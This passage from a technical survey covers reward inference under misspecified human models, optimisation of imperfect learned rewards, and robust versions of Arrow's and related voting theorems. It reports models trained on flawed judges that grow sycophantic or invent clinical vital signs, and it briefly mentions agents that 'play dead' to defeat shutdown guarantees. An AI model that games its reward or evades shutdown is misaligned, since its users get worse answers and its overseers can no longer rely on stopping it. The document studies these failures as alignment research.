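The guarantees of the off-switch game only help people if the AI has a roughly correct idea of what they want. One way to get that idea is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. An IRL algorithm, or learner, needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to her actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three that most algorithms use:

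- Optimality: she always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.
- Maximal causal entropy: she maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Her odds of picking tea are about 2.7 to 1, or e to 1, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee.

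Real people don't fit any of these models. For example, most IRL research assumes that people discount the future by the same proportion in each period, but a large body of evidence suggests that their discounting is closer to hyperbolic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic behavioural model will ever be completely correct. They add that if small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, the problem may be practically insurmountable.

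### Which errors are harmless?

To make the question precise, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes a model f, but the person really follows g. The learner sees the policy that g produces from her true reward, and looks for a reward from which f would produce the same policy. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

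1. Every reward that fits in this way is within a distance ε of the true one.
2. The same would be true if the person really followed f.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that it considers impossible.
4. The two models differ.

The ordinary distance between reward functions is a poor measure here because it depends on their scale, like the distance between utility functions in the first section. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance called STARC, which removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it compares policies, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way,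 to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case.

By this measure, the learner can misjudge how decisive someone is without harm. If differences in value affect the tea drinker's choices twice as strongly as the learner assumes, tea is worth only 0.5 more to her than coffee, but the learner still ranks her options correctly. The ranking stays correct however large the error in the assumed strength.

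In general, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers nearly the right reward exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent with a slightly different reward. An example is someone who slightly overestimates how much she likes tea. A learner that assumes optimality can make a large error even when its model is right, because someone who always picks tea reveals nothing about how she ranks coffee and water.

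Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper also considers a weaker standard, under which two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. By this standard, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a correct reward for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, because it always infers that the most frequent action is the best. However, that reward may not be accurate enough to use in a different environment.

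### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate explain why with an environment that has three states, where an agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle one. Suppose the direct route pays 1, and consider two possible reward functions for the indirect route:

| Reward function | First step | Second step | Value with discount factor 0.90 | Value with discount factor 0.91 |
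|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −900 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

A person with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves the same way under A and B, since both make the direct route better by 1. Suppose her true reward is B, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91. At 0.91, A still makes the direct route better by 1, but B makes the indirect route better by 9. A therefore fits her behaviour perfectly and B doesn't, so the learner may infer A. At this discount factor, A and B rank the only two policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

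Skalse and Abate prove that something similar can happen in every environment where actions make a difference. For any two different discount factors, however close, none of the three standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

Whether this does any harm depends on how people use the inferred reward. A system that plans in the same environment, with reward A and the same wrong discount factor, takes the direct route just as the person does. But if she would use 0.91 on reflection and uses 0.90 out of impatience, the system repeats her mistake and she loses 9 in discounted reward. Correcting the discount factor afterwards can also cause harm. The learner could equally well have inferred a reward of 910 for the first step and −1,000 for the second. Their discounted total is 0 at 0.91 but 10 at 0.90, so if a developer then changed the discount factor to the correct 0.90, the system would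 start taking the wrong route.

The example needs large rewards that almost cancel. If no reward could exceed 10, changing the discount factor by 0.01 would change the value of the indirect route by at most 0.1, and the ranking could flip only if the two routes were nearly tied. The same change has a larger effect in longer tasks, since a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 50 with 0.98. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

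Errors about how the environment works cause the same problem. Suppose someone moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes her right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. We can't tell from her behaviour which one is hers, but on a grid that isn't slippery, going right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

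### Choices that are almost random

Slight errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead the learner. Someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the learner infers opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every behavioural model in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality.

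This is another near-tie, and it is often harmless. If her choices are almost random because she hardly cares, a mistake does her little harm, but it might do her a lot of harm if the reason is that she can't tell the two cups apart. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that barely affect any choice, as the payments of 900 and 1,000 did.

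### When the error stays proportional

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, although it also starts with a worst case. The paper measures error in the behavioural model by relative entropy, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. It proves that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest possible. Each demonstrated action is also the one that person was most likely to take in that situation.

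The proof gives this person a narrow spike of extra probability at each demonstrated action, but only if she has one particular reward. The learner's model of her omits the spikes, so it draws the wrong conclusion about her reward from those actions. As Hong and colleagues point out, this is unlikely in practice. If the relative entropy is at most 0.0002, Pinsker's inequality implies that her action has at most about a 1% chance of landing in a very narrow spike in any situation. The chance that ten actions in a row do so is then at most about one in 10²⁰.

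The positive result requires the model to be strongly log-concave with a constant c, which means that as the parameters move away from the best-fitting ones, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average relative entropy between the person's true behaviour and the model's prediction.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let K be the relative entropy when the model uses the true parameters. Relative entropy cannot be negative, so no other parameters can improve the fit by more than K. If the learner's parameters are a distance d from the true ones, they fit better by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 is at most K.

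For example, suppose someone values tea 1 more than coffee and picks tea 75% of the time, instead of the 73.1% that the model predicts. If preferences can range from −2 to 2, c is about 0.105, and the bound on the error is 0.13. The learner infers a difference of 1.10, an error of 0.10.

Log-concavity can fail in simple environments. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid where going up is optimal when the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between, so someone who keeps going up might value the goal very little or very highly. Skalse and Abate criticise the condition as opaque and also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best.

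These assumptions explain why the two groups reach different conclusions. In the three-state example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can add 910 to the reward for the first step and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second without changing the fit. The constant c is therefore zero, and Hong and colleagues' theorem gives no bound. Errors in the inferred reward stay proportional to errors in the behavioural model only for changes in reward that would alter the predicted behaviour.

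Even where the theorem applies, its bound can be too loose to be informative. Hong and colleagues show that the relative entropy is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. But with five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula gives an upper bound of 167, whereas the relative entropy in the tea example was 0.0009.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

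Hong and colleagues tested their result on grid navigation and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated demonstrators who were impatient, misunderstood the environment or were still learning the task. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the assumed model got closer to the demonstrator's real behaviour, the error in the reward shrank, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward.

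But in each test the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. It therefore could not have inferred the large rewards that cancel out in Skalse and Abate's examples.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares more kinds of bias. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person had some other bias made the inferences much worse, both in randomly generated environments and in a driving simulation. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong parameter did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A slightly wrong discount factor may therefore be less harmful in typical environments than the worst case suggests.

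Developers could also try to learn the behavioural model from data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a person's behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both their reward and their behavioural model. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by learning from a separate dataset of demonstrations, but its guarantee requires these to come from the same distribution as the demonstrations it later interprets. This replaces an assumption about psychology with one about data, which may also hold only approximately.

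### Watching people in more than one environment

Observing someone in a second environment can reveal much of what observing them in the first does not. Suppose the learner in the three-state example also learns how she values a version where the 1,000 arrives one step later. With reward B and a discount factor of 0.90, this version is worth −90 to her. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, it now has two equations and infers payments of −1,000 and 1,099 instead of −900 and 1,000. It still picks the wrong route if 0.91 is how she would weigh the future on reflection. But the inferred payments are now wrong by only about 10%, whereas before they could have been almost anything.

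In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) develop a method for choosing which environments to observe. They also prove a stability result for imperfect demonstrators, which applies when a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. In that case, the error in the behavioural model adds a loss that more demonstrations don't remove, but that is at most proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall.

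This is the same kind of harmless error that Skalse and Abate identified, and "close" is defined very strictly. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour may differ by at most 1/202,000, while the reward itself can have a size of up to 1. For a reward of size 1, misjudging the demonstrator's randomness by more than 0.0005% already violates the condition. Impatience generally violates it too, because no single reward would explain an impatient person's choices in every environment.

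### Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong everywhere

Suppose a system has learned a reward function and now optimises it. If the learned reward is within ε of the true one in every situation, the loss is easy to bound. For any policy, the true and learned totals differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ),

the same limit as for action values in the first section. Like the agent that followed an adviser in the second section, the system loses at most twice this, or 2ε/(1−γ).

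With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 in the rewards reduces the total discounted reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 100. No better bound exists in general. If an agent must choose permanently between two jobs whose true rewards differ by just under 2ε per step, errors of ε in opposite directions can make it choose the worse one.

### Optimising a reward that is right on average

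Developers usually know only a learned reward's average error on some data, which gives no such guarantee. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step in an office and nothing in a storeroom. The people who produced the training data spent one step in 10,000 in the storeroom. The learned reward is correct in the office but gives 1 per step in the storeroom, so its average error is 0.0001. If the error were at most 0.0001 everywhere, the loss would be at most 0.02. Instead, the agent goes to the storeroom and stays there, losing all 50 points it could have earned. If people had visited the storeroom even less, the average error would have been smaller, but the loss would have been the same.

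If the data includes every situation, a small enough average error does give a guarantee, because the error in any one situation is at most the average error divided by that situation's share of the data. In this example, limiting the loss to 1 requires an error of at most 0.005 in every situation, and so an average error of at most 0.0000005. This is a special case of the result from Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* described in the first section.

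The bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) multiplies the training error by a coefficient that grows as the optimised policy moves away from the training data. The agent in the example spends 10,000 times as much of its time in the storeroom as people did, so an average error of 0.0001 becomes an error of 1 at every step.

### Penalties for changing a language model

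Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study an idealised version of this training, which multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × learned reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation.

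In their example, good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but an automated judge scores the bad ones higher. Suppose it gives good outputs 0 and bad ones 1, and the original model produces a bad output once in 1,000 times. The judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is then only 0.004. Training with β = 5 raises the share of bad outputs to 13%, and training with β = 10 raises it to 96%.

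Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the regret, including the penalty, is at most

β/2 × coverage × variance of the judge's error.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the data used to check the judge. This maximum covers training on the judge's reward, on the true reward and on every mixture of the two. If the data come from the original model, the bound in this example is about 0.005 for β = 1. For β = 10, the bound is about 19, while the actual regret is 1.6.

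The penalty therefore makes the guarantee stable. If the rewards stay within a range of 1, the coverage factor can't exceed e^β, so for a fixed β the regret approaches zero as the variance does. But when β is 10, e^β is about 22,000, so the judge would have to be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful.

### Checking the outputs that training will favour

Developers can also reduce the coverage factor by changing which outputs they check. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which starts from the outputs that a model trained on the uncorrected judge would produce and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. People label these outputs, and developers use the labels to correct the judge before the real training.

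One experiment used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's reward raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's outputs left the error rate above 33%, because those outputs were almost always correct and so rarely exposed the judge's mistake. With 256 labels from envelope sampling instead, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

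In another experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded completeness. The original model invented three or more vital signs, such as blood pressure readings, in 1.6% of its notes. After the team revised the judge's instructions using eight of the original model's notes and trained the model with the revised judge, the share rose to 19.8%. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling instead, the share was 1.0%. The reference ratings came from GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians, so any mistakes it shared with the judge would have gone unnoticed.

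The proof that envelope sampling gives the best worst-case coverage assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's on the outputs that a model trained on the judge would produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this.

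## Does Arrow's impossibility theorem survive when its conditions nearly hold?

A system that learns what people want usually has to learn from many people, who often disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat merging people's judgments into one score per answer as an election. They show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the standard method ranks answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

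Elections have their own impossibility results. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and decide, for every pair, which option the group prefers. He set three conditions:

- Transitivity: the group's preferences never form a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's preference between A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

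Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking, meets all three conditions. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes Abhilash Mishra's 2023 argument that AI alignment faces the same limit because no voting rule can combine diverse preferences without violating some essential principle.

Majority voting on each pair breaks transitivity. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

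Borda scores never form a cycle, but they break IIA. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone adds B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats each of the other two answers 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time, for an average of 70%, so B overtakes A even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many such near-duplicates.

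### Rules that rarely produce a cycle

With three options and n voters, there are 6ⁿ possible elections, and Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one of them goes wrong. For 30 voters, that could mean one election in about 2 × 10²³, a failure rate a designer could easily accept.

Some rules come close to meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Take a rule that ranks A above B above C, and reverses its ranking of a pair only when every voter disagrees with it. It satisfies unanimity and IIA exactly, and nobody is a dictator. It can produce a cycle only if everyone prefers C to A. If 30 voters choose their rankings at random, the chance of that is below one in a billion. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to show that a nearly consistent rule can satisfy unanimity exactly without being close to a dictatorship. But the rule is a poor way around Arrow's theorem,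 since it almost always ignores the voters.

In 2002 the mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether a voting rule that satisfies IIA and rarely produces cycles must be close to a dictatorship or to a rule that breaks unanimity. He assumed that voters choose their rankings independently, with all rankings equally likely. Two rules are close if they give different results in at most a share ε of elections.

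Mossel (2009) proved in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that Arrow's theorem survives when its conditions nearly hold, for any number of voters. With three options, the rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and never produce a cycle follow one voter's ranking, reverse one voter's ranking, or always put the same option first or last. A rule that satisfies IIA is within ε of one of these if its chance of a cycle is at most e^(−C/ε²¹), where C is a fixed positive number. Halving ε multiplies the exponent by about two million, so the allowed chance of a cycle quickly becomes tiny as ε shrinks.

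*A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) replaced this bound with C(ε/k²)³, where ε is the distance, k is the number of options and C is a different constant. Halving the distance now makes the permitted chance of a cycle only eight times smaller. Arrow's theorem is therefore stable in the sense of Hyers's theorem on additive functions, provided that the list of cycle-free rules includes those that ignore the voters.

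### Majority voting on three options

Majority voting is far from every cycle-free rule, so it must produce cycles fairly often. Each pairwise verdict (A over B, B over C, C over A) scores +1 if the first option wins and −1 if it loses. A cycle occurs when all three scores are equal. If the rule treats the options alike, the chance of a cycle is (1+3s)/4, where s is the average product of two of the scores.

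A random voter's scores on two of these pairs agree in two of the six rankings and differ in four, so their average product is −1/3. Mossel (2020) calculates in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that, under majority rule, s approaches 1 − 2arccos(−1/3)/π, or about −0.216, as the number of such voters grows. The chance of a cycle is then about 8.8%. With three voters it is 5.6%, so adding voters doesn't make cycles less likely.

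Kalai used the same formula to answer his question for rules that treat all options alike. We can write such a rule's result on a pair of options as a weighted sum of products of votes, where the squared weights add up to 1. A product of j votes adds its squared weight times (−1/3)ʲ to s. Per unit of squared weight, single votes contribute −1/3 and longer products contribute at least −1/27, so the chance of a cycle is at least 2/9 of the total squared weight on products of two or more votes.

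So if cycles are rare, the verdict is almost a weighted sum of single votes. Such a sum takes many values when several voters have substantial weights, but a verdict can only be +1 or −1, so one voter must have nearly all the weight. For majority voting, about 36% of the squared weight is on longer products, so this argument gives a minimum cycle probability of 8.1%, close to the true 8.8%.

Rules that favour some options need a harder proof. Mossel's proof uses pivotal voters, whose vote alone would change the group's verdict on a pair. If one voter is pivotal for A against B and another for B against C, the two can create a cycle by changing their votes, whatever the group's verdict on C against A. Mossel shows that if two different voters are each pivotal often enough, they are sometimes pivotal in the same election, and a cycle then follows with a probability of at least 1/36. If nobody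 is often pivotal, the vote totals roughly follow a bell curve, and cycles occur unless some option nearly always comes first or last. If only one voter is often pivotal, the rule either produces cycles or is close to a dictatorship by that voter.

### Why the cube, and how large is the constant?

Keller also shows that the cube is correct up to logarithmic factors. Suppose a rule always ranks A above B. It ranks B above C only if an unusually large majority does, and likewise for C above A. With many random voters, we can set the threshold so that each of these two rankings occurs in 1% of elections. Ruling out either one makes cycles impossible, so the rule is within 1% of a cycle-free one.

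A cycle requires both exceptions at once. If they were independent, they would occur together in 100 elections per million. But voters who prefer B to C tend not to prefer C to A, which reduces the number to about 3.5. Halving the frequency of each exception reduces the number by a factor of 7.5, to about 0.46.

The weak point of these theorems is the constant C. Keller describes the value the proof gives as extremely low. Mossel has a version with explicit numbers, but its bound weakens as the number of voters grows. For 100 voters and three options, it implies that a rule more than 9% away from every cycle-free rule produces a cycle in at least 3 of every 10¹⁷ elections. Majority voting actually produces one in almost 9 of every 100.

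Many other group decisions have the same kind of stability. *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (2025) shows this for any set of logically linked yes-or-no questions that a group votes on separately. If the group's answers are nearly always consistent, its voting rules are close to rules whose answers are always consistent. Filmus extends this to groups that sort objects into categories and must leave no category empty. Rules that nearly always meet this requirement are again close to a dictatorship or to a constant.

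### Rare opportunities to manipulate

People who know how a system combines their judgments may also have a reason to misreport them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic reporting among the problems in training from human feedback that social choice theory can help analyse. The main result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that if a rule picks a single winner and at least three options can win, either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

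Mossel's lecture notes give an example with two voters, who rank four options a-b-c-d and c-a-d-b. The option with the lowest sum of ranks wins, so a wins with 1 + 2 = 3. If the second voter instead reports c-d-b-a, the sum for a rises to 5 and c wins with 4. The second voter prefers c to a, and so gets a better result by misreporting.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that manipulation, like cycles, is not too rare to matter, at least for three options and random voters. For each voter, they take the probability that a random false ranking helps that voter. These probabilities sum to at least Cε⁶, where ε is the rule's distance from dictatorships and from rules with only two possible winners. The proof turns a rule that is hard to manipulate into a pairwise rule with few cycles, then applies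 the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, so C is tiny because their constant is. For rules that treat the options alike, the bound improves to C′ε² with a reasonable constant.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, cover any number of options. If a rule is at least ε away from every rule that nobody can manipulate, then the share of elections in which someone can gain by lying is at least

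ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

With ten voters, four options and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 10⁻²²¹. The exact theorem is much more informative here, since it guarantees that at least one of the 24¹⁰ possible elections is manipulable, a fraction of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The new bound exceeds the exact theorem's only from about 226 voters, when both are around 10⁻³¹². For rules that treat the options alike, *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) gives a larger bound of ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴), but it is still only about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ in the ten-voter example.

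Mossel and Rácz say that they didn't try to optimise these numbers. They wanted to show that the share shrinks no faster than a power of n and k, because some researchers had hoped that manipulations would be too hard for a computer to find. Their theorem implies that random trial and error can find a manipulation in polynomial time, but with n⁶⁷ in the formula, this is not a practical threat. Some decline with n is also unavoidable, because when the option with the most first places wins, a single voter can change the result in only about one in √n elections.

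### Voters who aren't random

Real people don't rank options at random. Suppose the options are a short, a medium and a long answer, and nobody ranks medium last. Everyone who prefers short to medium then also prefers medium to long. If they form a majority, the group ranks short first, medium second and long last. If a majority prefers long to medium, the group's ranking is the reverse. If medium beats both alternatives, there is no cycle either. For such rankings, majority voting with an odd number of voters therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.

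This escape still works when some voters are exceptions. Suppose a share η of voters rank medium last, split equally between short first and long first, and the rest are split equally among the other four rankings. On average, medium then gets 0.75(1−η) of the vote against each alternative, which is a majority if η is less than a third. With η = 0.2 and 1,001 voters, medium fails to come first in fewer than one in a billion elections. At exactly a third, all six rankings are equally likely and the chance of a cycle returns to 8.8%. Above a third, medium almost always comes last and cycles disappear again. The uniformly random voters in the theorems are therefore a boundary case for majority voting.

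Mossel's theorem remains true for η = 0.2, because it extends to voters who choose independently from any distribution that gives every ranking some probability. Majority voting satisfies it because it is close to the rule that always puts medium first. That would be an awful rule in general, but these voters do prefer medium, so the theorem's conclusion is no longer a problem. The bound also gets weaker when some rankings are rare. In Mossel's version for distributions where each ranking is as likely as its reverse, the exponent of 21 becomes 3 + 1/(2α²), where α is the probability of the rarest ranking. At α = 0.01, the exponent is 5,003.

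Voters also influence each other. In *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, Koehler and Mossel (2020) model each voter as drawn towards the opinions of all the others with strength β. With three options, the chance that majority voting produces a cycle falls from 8.8% at β = 0 to 3.9% at β = 0.5 and 0.9% at β = 0.7. Up to β = 0.75, the quantitative theorem still applies to every rule that satisfies IIA. Beyond that, a consensus forms and majority cycles become exponentially rare as the number of voters grows. This is a more satisfying escape than the last one because the consensus differs from election to election and majority voting follows it.

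Influence within small groups doesn't have this effect. When Koehler and Mossel let voters influence each other only in pairs, the chance of a cycle falls from 8.8% to about 7.1% as the influence grows stronger, then rises back to 8.8%, because two people who always agree act like one voter. The quantitative theorem holds at every strength of influence.

Data from real elections mostly support the optimists. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections. It finds one in 74% of 22,309 online polls, which typically had far fewer voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports 86% for a mixed collection and 37% for rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, at least one option tied some comparisons but lost none.

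AI training may be a harder case because there are so many possible answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain, and attributes this to a growing pool of annotators. But for uniformly random voters, the cause has to be the number of options, because with three options the chance of a cycle levels off at 8.8% as voters are added. A hundred answers contain 33 non-overlapping groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 95%.

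Structure in the answers might help, as it did with their length. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares preferences that are linear in a fixed embedding to the restricted sets of rankings that voting theorists study. But linearity alone is a weak restriction, because linear preferences can rank any three answers in all six ways unless the answers lie on a line in the embedding.

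### Relaxing independence

The theorems above allow rare cycles but require IIA to hold exactly. In reward learning, scores never form a cycle but do depend on irrelevant alternatives. *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) proves a robust theorem closer to this case. It uses a variant of IIA in which an option's position in the group's ranking depends only on its positions in the individual rankings. With k options, if the total rate of violations is at most ε, the rule is within a constant times k⁸ε of a rule whose output is fixed or depends on a single voter. Since k⁸ is 6,561 for three options and 390,625 for five, the bound is vacuous unless violations are extremely rare.

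Sana and colleagues grade Arrow's axioms on a scale from 0 to 1. To score independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), they remove each candidate in turn and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. Their unanimity score falls as the group's ranking overrides larger majorities. In a Scottish council election with five candidates, the Borda rule scored 0.93 for IIA, because the five removals changed the order of two pairs out of 30, and 1 for unanimity. Ranking candidates by first-place votes scored 0.80 and 0.44. Borda most often had the highest scores across 1,070 Scottish elections.

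They also state a "Quantitative Arrow's Theorem": a rule is a dictatorship if and only if its IIA score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0 in every election. An IIA score of 1 in every election is the exact IIA axiom, so this restates Arrow's theorem in new notation. A robust theorem would have to assume only that the IIA score is at least 1−ε. For three options, such a theorem follows immediately because the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so any rule that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship must score 2/3 or less in some election. With ten options, the smallest possible violation is 1/360, and the same argument guarantees only a violation of that size in some election. It also doesn't show how common such elections are.

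*The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) proposes grading a rule by the probability that it satisfies one or more axioms at once. This puts different combinations of axioms on one scale, which helps in choosing between rules, but the scale alone doesn't show that a rule must be nearly dictatorial to score high.

Eric Maskin's 2025 relaxation goes further and changes the conclusion. As Sana and colleagues explain, Maskin allows the group's choice between A and B to depend also on how many options each voter ranks between them, as a sign of how strongly the voter feels. This weaker condition can single out the Borda rule, but it doesn't solve the problem of paraphrases. In the earlier example, the 40% who preferred B ranked B′ between B and A, so the paraphrase made their preference look stronger.

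### A stable way to combine utilities

Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result by using more information, namely utilities over lotteries, which measure how strongly people feel. It also doesn't require Arrow's independence condition. In Nascimento's version, described in the first section, if unanimity (the Pareto condition) is violated by at most ε, the group's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

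The converse has a short proof. Suppose the group's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. If everyone rates x at least as high as y, the sum does too, so the group's utility can rate y above x by at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The proof of the harder direction uses the minimax theorem to find the weights. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from the group's utility to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

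For example, suppose two users disagree about whether an assistant should answer a question, but neither cares whether the answer is formal or casual. The assistant's utilities are 0 for refusing, 0.9 for a casual answer and 1 for a formal one. It violates the Pareto condition by 0.1, because it prefers the formal answer when both users are indifferent. A weight of 0.95 on the user who wants an answer and 0 on the other produces utilities of 0, 0.95 and 0.95, which are all within 0.05 of the assistant's. If the assistant valued a casual answer at 0, the violation would be 1 and the bound on the error would be 0.5. That bound would be vacuous, since a constant utility of 0.5 is equally close.

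This bound contains no unknown constant and doesn't grow with the number of people or outcomes, unlike the bounds on voting rules. A system that maximises the weighted sum falls at most ε short of the group's maximum utility. The result also extends to cases where the group's utility is only within δ of an expected utility function. That function violates the Pareto condition by at most ε + 2δ, so the group's utility is within ε/2 + 2δ of a weighted sum.

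Nascimento's theorem implies very little about fairness, however, because some of the weights can be zero. A utility function that copies one member's and gives everyone else zero weight satisfies the Pareto condition exactly. An additional condition rules out zero weights when ε = 0, but not when ε is positive.

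## Can an arbitrarily small departure reverse a result?

Some shutdown guarantees failed as soon as their assumptions did, as with Nascimento's condition against zero weights. An agent could "play dead" in a world arbitrarily similar to a safe one, and a trivial gain could defeat utility indifference. Game theory and logic have well-understood examples of such reversals, and in some of them, defining "almost" differently restores the result.

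### Messages that might not arrive

Many theorems in game theory assume common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Alignment Forum post *contra common knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that falling slightly short of common knowledge can make a large difference, and *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) works through a version with numbers.

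Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. With probability 0.51 the situation is ordinary, and they get 2 each if both choose A. With probability 0.49 there is an opportunity, and they get 2 each if both choose B. A player who chooses A when there is an opportunity gets 0. In both situations, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4.

Only Lizzi can see whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability ε. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

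If ε is zero, the opportunity is common knowledge and both players can choose B, since neither gains by switching to A alone. If ε is positive, B is never a sensible choice. With ε = 0.01, the argument goes as follows:

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows the situation is ordinary and chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the situation is ordinary or Lizzi's first message went missing. The odds are 0.51 to 0.0049, so Joanna is about 99% sure that the situation is ordinary and Lizzi will choose A. She chooses A too.
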